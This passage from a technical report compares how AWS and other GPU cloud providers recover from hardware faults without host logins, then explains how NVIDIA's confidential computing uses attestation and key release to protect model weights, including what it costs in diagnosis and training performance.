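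Nanos and colleagues tested HyperPod by simulating hardware failures. HyperPod identified the failures in under two minutes and added healthy replacements to the cluster in under 20. With Amazon's checkpointless training, a job on four servers with H200 GPUs recovered in 1 minute 45 seconds. Amazon says an ordinary restart from a checkpoint takes 15 minutes.

A 4,096-GPU job that failed every 6.1 hours would lose 5.5 percent of its time if it waited 20 minutes for each replacement, but about 0.5 percent if it recovered in 1 minute 45 seconds. The faster recovery requires spare servers already in the cluster. Amazon developed the method for its own Nova models and has used it on more than 1,000 GPUs.

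HyperPod's replacement time compares well with the 20 to 40 minutes that CoreWeave gives for a server without an advance replacement, even though CoreWeave's engineers can obtain root. At Radiant, a cloud company formerly called Ori, SemiAnalysis simulated a simple hardware failure and saw no automatic alert or replacement in 18 hours. Nanos and colleagues don't say what access Radiant's staff have, but they report that the company had no automated background checks, which is enough to explain the result.

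These comparisons suggest that a provider can replace servers quickly without logging in to them. They don't show how well AWS handles difficult faults, because a simulated failure normally produces a symptom that the software can already detect.

### Why customers find network faults hard to debug

Users complain more about AWS's network than about its handling of broken GPUs. Most large GPU clusters use InfiniBand or a similar form of Ethernet, but AWS connects its servers with its own network card, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). Users told SemiAnalysis that getting EFA to match the speed of other networks could take several engineers weeks or months.

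Finding a fault is also slow. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, doesn't work with EFA directly, so a message passes through a plugin, a general networking library and several layers of driver software before it reaches the card. When a collective hangs, the only error may be a timeout. InfiniBand users can test the physical connection with standard tools, but EFA users have no access below the driver. Nanos and colleagues write that customers have to pursue the problem through support tickets. Unexplained slowdowns are especially hard to diagnose because another customer's traffic may be the cause.

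AWS's network design explains most of this. The extra layers of software run inside the customer's instance, where the customer already has root, so letting AWS's staff log in to the host would not simplify that software. Below the driver, customers lack information about the card and the switches. AWS could provide more of it through an API without giving anyone a shell. A provider could also use InfiniBand while keeping its staff off the hosts.

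The no-login rule may still add some delay. If a problem lies between the driver and the switch, AWS's engineers can't watch the host while the customer's job is failing, so they have to rely on existing logs or reproduce the problem elsewhere. SemiAnalysis doesn't attribute any complaint to the rule, but its reviewers were looking from the customer's side and might not have noticed.

The direct cost of ongoing network debugging also appears small. In its model of a 5,184-GPU cluster, SemiAnalysis assumes that two engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, spend one week a month on it. That comes to about $92,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of the $182 million rent for the GPUs. The month of paid testing and tuning before training starts costs much more, at 2.8 percent of a three-year contract. These figures are assumptions, and they leave out the cost of jobs that fail because of network problems.

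The way AWS repairs rack-sized systems is another problem that root access would not solve. If one tray in a GB200 rack fails, AWS requires customers to move their work off all 18 trays before anyone repairs it. This takes 72 GPUs out of use instead of four. Nanos and colleagues report that other providers can replace a tray while the rest of the rack keeps running.

### The missing failure rates

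AWS tells customers that hardware faults are routine in large clusters, but it doesn't publish how often its GPUs fail. SemiAnalysis's cost model assumes that AWS's GPUs fail as rarely as those of the best neoclouds, so it can't show whether the lack of host logins makes AWS less reliable. Meta's failure rates come from its own clusters, which have different hardware and workloads.

Large customers evidently accept this arrangement. OpenAI has agreed to spend $38 billion over seven years on AWS servers with GB200 and GB300 GPUs. The size of the contract is weak evidence of reliability, though, since OpenAI may have chosen AWS for its capacity or price.

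A useful comparison of AWS with similar clusters whose operators keep root would need the number of failures per million GPU-hours, how long each faulty server stays out of service, and the share of returned GPUs that fail again with the same fault. The last measure would show poor diagnosis most clearly. AWS could also provide data that no other company has on how many problems its engineers had to reproduce on debugging hardware because they could not log in, and how many of those they solved.

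## NVIDIA's design for servers whose operator cannot read the workload

With confidential computing, the operator's engineers can keep root access to the host, but the hardware should stop them from reading the workload's memory, including the model weights. They could therefore watch a failing network card or PCIe connection while the customer's job runs. Amazon's engineers cannot do this because they cannot log in to the host.

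NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the H100. It also publishes guidance, last updated in June 2026, on running a proprietary model this way on servers the model's owner doesn't control.

### What root on the host can still reach

The workload runs in a confidential virtual machine. An AMD or Intel processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine or cut off its network, but it cannot read the machine's memory.

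GPUs compute on unencrypted data, so they need their own barrier against the host. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory. The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts it inside its protected memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that this design protects against software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a probe on the PCIe connection. It doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks or prevent an operator from turning the GPU off.

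The host also loses most of its access to the GPU's registers, small storage locations that control the chip and report its state. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to read all 4.2 million locations in an H100's register space from the host. About 333,000 (7.94 percent) returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA hasn't explained publicly what all of the exposed registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to do so.

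A baseboard management controller (BMC) can normally read a GPU's performance counters and update its firmware. In confidential mode, the BMC receives only basic information about the GPU's health. NVIDIA also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port.

These barriers depend on the main processor as well as the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's protections. AMD and Intel have to fix these flaws with firmware updates, so root access to the host remains dangerous if the operator is slow to install them.

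### Attestation before the keys

The virtual machine starts without the key to the model. It first has to pass attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software and settings it is running. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence:

1. The model's owner builds and signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
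2. The operator prepares the host, puts the GPUs in confidential mode and starts the image.
3. A verifier sends a random number. The virtual machine returns signed measurements of the processor, the GPUs and its own software, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, a changed image or a GPU in the wrong mode.
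5. A key service checks the result and sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of a component, such as a piece of firmware. Even a small change to the component produces a different fingerprint.

### What diagnosis loses

NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. The firewalls also block Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for tracing a program's performance. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) warns that CUDA's event timers, which measure how long work takes on the GPU, are inaccurate.

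These losses matter most for slow GPUs, which engineers find by comparing timings. They matter less for silent data corruption, because a tenant can still check for it by replaying the job inside its own virtual machine.

A separate developer mode restores the counters while keeping the encryption. The attestation report shows that the GPU is in this mode, so attestation fails. An engineer can therefore profile a test model, but a correctly configured key service won't release the key for the real model.

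NVIDIA tells operators not to install its GPU driver on the host. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so Xid messages should appear in that machine's log, as they do on Amazon's EC2. The operator sees them only if the model's owner sends them out.

It is less clear whether NVIDIA's own test tools work on confidential servers. In its design for Kubernetes clusters, NVIDIA installs DCGM on ordinary servers but not on the hosts of confidential ones, where it would have no driver to work with. The operations guide's list of unsupported features includes neither DCGM nor EUD, which is weak evidence that they work inside the virtual machine. DCGM readings that depend on performance counters would be missing. It is safer to run EUD after the workload has left and the operator has returned the GPUs to ordinary mode.

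### Limits on Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its 2026 software list support for the H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation, and the B200 and RTX PRO 6000, from the Blackwell generation.

| GPU | GPUs per confidential virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | One | – |
| H100, H200 in "Protected PCIe" mode | Eight | Unencrypted over NVLink |
| B200 | One | – |
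| B200 in multi-GPU mode | Up to eight | Encrypted over NVLink |
| RTX PRO 6000 | One | – |

In the multi-GPU modes, all the GPUs on a host must belong to the same virtual machine. One broken GPU can therefore force the operator to restart a virtual machine with eight GPUs. This matters little for training, since most operators already remove the whole server when a GPU fails.

Protected PCIe mode can also cause crashes. The GPU uses a new counter value for each encrypted transfer, and NVIDIA (2025) says in its August release notes that the application crashes if these values run out. Because this mode can't replace its encryption keys during a run, the user has to restart the virtual machine. During training, the user could do this just after saving a checkpoint. Profiling tools such as Nsight also don't work in this mode, according to the same notes.

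### What the operator sees

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* states that monitoring should give operators enough information to keep the service running, but not enough to reconstruct confidential data.

| Source | Operators receive | Operators must not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Health of the processor, memory, drives, network and GPUs; GPU mode; firmware state | Contents of the virtual machine |
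| Virtual machine | Service health, throughput, latency, GPU utilization, application errors | Prompts, responses, weights, decrypted intermediate data |
| Attestation and key service | Machine identity, software version, decision, time, reason for any failure | Keys, confidential model names, customer data |

The model's owner decides which events the workload reports, and the operator decides whether to collect them. The owner must also keep secrets out of debugging records.

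The guidance also defines a break-glass procedure, which is stricter than CoreWeave's approved root logins. The operator can restart or replace the virtual machine but gets no unencrypted keys or interactive access past the boundary set by the model's owner. If an emergency repair changes a measured component, the key service stops releasing production keys until someone reviews, approves and registers the new measurement.

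An urgent firmware fix could therefore keep a server out of use even after staff install it correctly. Operators can avoid much of this delay by getting the new measurement approved before they update the fleet.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists six failure modes:

| Failure | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| The launch settings are incomplete or the image isn't approved | A refused launch that names the missing setting, image or device |
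| Firmware, GPU or software measurements don't match | A refused attestation with a reason code |
| A GPU is not in confidential mode | A device error or refused attestation that names the mode |
| Reference data or certificates are missing or out of date | A verification error that names the missing or expired item |
| The key service is down or refuses the request | An error with the key's ID and the policy version |
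| Someone attempts a blocked SSH or debugging login | A refusal that names the blocked route and the policy |

An operator could diagnose most of these six from the messages alone. But all six concern the protection system, and none covers a failing GPU or memory chip. The guidance does list GPU resets as a runbook topic.

Attestation can also fail on a working server. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* has listed a known issue in which GPU attestation may report a mismatched measurement, and said Google and NVIDIA were working on a fix. Replacing the GPU would not help if the spare had the same mismatch.

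The appendix also includes tests to run before deployment. Staff try to log in by SSH, open a console and copy the virtual machine's memory from the host. Each attempt must fail or go through break-glass without exposing the model. They also change launch settings, such as the number of virtual processors, and confirm that the key service does not release the key.

### What health data can reveal

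Health data can reveal how a customer uses a model even if it contains none of the model's weights. Regular drops in GPU utilization may show the operator when a training job saves checkpoints. Response times can indicate roughly how long answers are, and a new software version in the attestation log may reveal when a developer has updated its model.

Some information also reaches the host without any monitoring software. Gu and colleagues intercepted the messages between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. The contents were encrypted, but most of the labels that track each command were not, so someone with root on the host could see which operations had finished. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The host could also see when the GPU recorded a program's illegal memory access, though the researchers considered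 this a low risk. They recommend encrypting the labels and disguising the timing.

These leaks are far less serious than a copy of the weights. A server that reports 751 metrics every 30 seconds, as in Upstage's cluster, sends about 100 bytes per second if each metric takes four bytes. Even if an attacker could replace every reading with model data, sending the 810 GB of weights in the largest Llama 3 model from one server would take more than 250 years. Free-text logs and crash dumps are more dangerous because they can be much larger and may contain pieces of memory.

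An operator could reduce the leakage by collecting readings less often or rounding them, but might then miss a brief warning of a fault. Fault codes are a better compromise, because an operator who sees "Xid 95 on GPU 3" knows which GPU to remove but learns almost nothing about the model.

### One memory fault from detection to replacement

NVIDIA's guidance has no worked example of a hardware fault, so the following sequence is a reconstruction from its documents. Suppose several servers run copies of the same model, and a GPU in one of them has an uncontained memory error (Xid 95).

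1. The driver inside the virtual machine records the error. Monitoring software sends the code and the GPU's number to the operator, if the model's owner has allowed this. Otherwise, the operator may see only that the service has stopped responding.
2. The operator's software sends new requests to the other servers.
3. Software in the virtual machine removes confidential details from its logs and exports them.
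4. The operator starts the approved image on a spare server, which passes attestation, receives the key and joins the service.
5. The operator shuts down the old virtual machine and resets its GPUs. This destroys the encryption keys and erases the GPUs' memory.
6. Staff log in to the empty server, run EUD and replace the GPU if necessary.
7. The repaired server passes attestation before it receives a key again. The new GPU has its own certificate from NVIDIA, so it may not need a new approval, but unapproved firmware would block the key.

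Staff have root only when there is no readable model on the server. Saving evidence of a fault is difficult because NVIDIA's log-collection script must run as root and the guidance blocks SSH logins to the virtual machine. The model's owner therefore has to build the script into the image in advance. Adding it later would change the image's measurement and require a new approval, and by then the fault may have disappeared.

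On Amazon's servers, tenants can still debug inside their own instances. NVIDIA's guidance is stricter because the model runs on another company's premises. The hardware doesn't require the stricter rule, so a developer renting confidential servers could let its own engineers log in to its virtual machines.

### Evidence for large training jobs

The guidance covers deployed models, as does much of NVIDIA's other evidence. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes an example that the security company Fortanix validated on servers with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports 98 percent of ordinary performance, but the benchmark measured models answering requests.

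NVIDIA says that confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability and advises operators to run several copies of a service. If 100 servers each run a copy of a model, losing one removes 1 percent of the capacity, but losing one would stop a synchronous training job that runs across all 100.

Attestation would also lengthen each recovery unless the spare servers had already passed it. If it added two minutes, a 4,096-GPU job that failed every 6.1 hours would lose about another 0.5 percent of its time. An outage of the key service could delay the job much longer, because the whole job would have to wait until a replacement server could obtain the key.

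The network is probably a bigger obstacle. Large training jobs normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory without going through the main processor. Both of NVIDIA's 2025 documents list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. The data must instead pass through the shared buffer. In early tests of the H100, NVIDIA measured about 4 GB per second between the main processor and the GPU, while a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB per second.

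Newer hardware may remove this bottleneck by letting the GPU exchange encrypted data directly with the virtual machine's memory. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for the necessary encryption in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's driver still used shared buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. On performance, they cite two 2025 studies of training on protected GPUs, by Lee and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. Evidence on reliability would need to include how often a large confidential job fails and how long it takes to recover.

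Fault-finding tools should be easier to carry over, because Meta's tracing of collectives and ByteDance's replays are part of the training software, which would run inside the confidential virtual machines.
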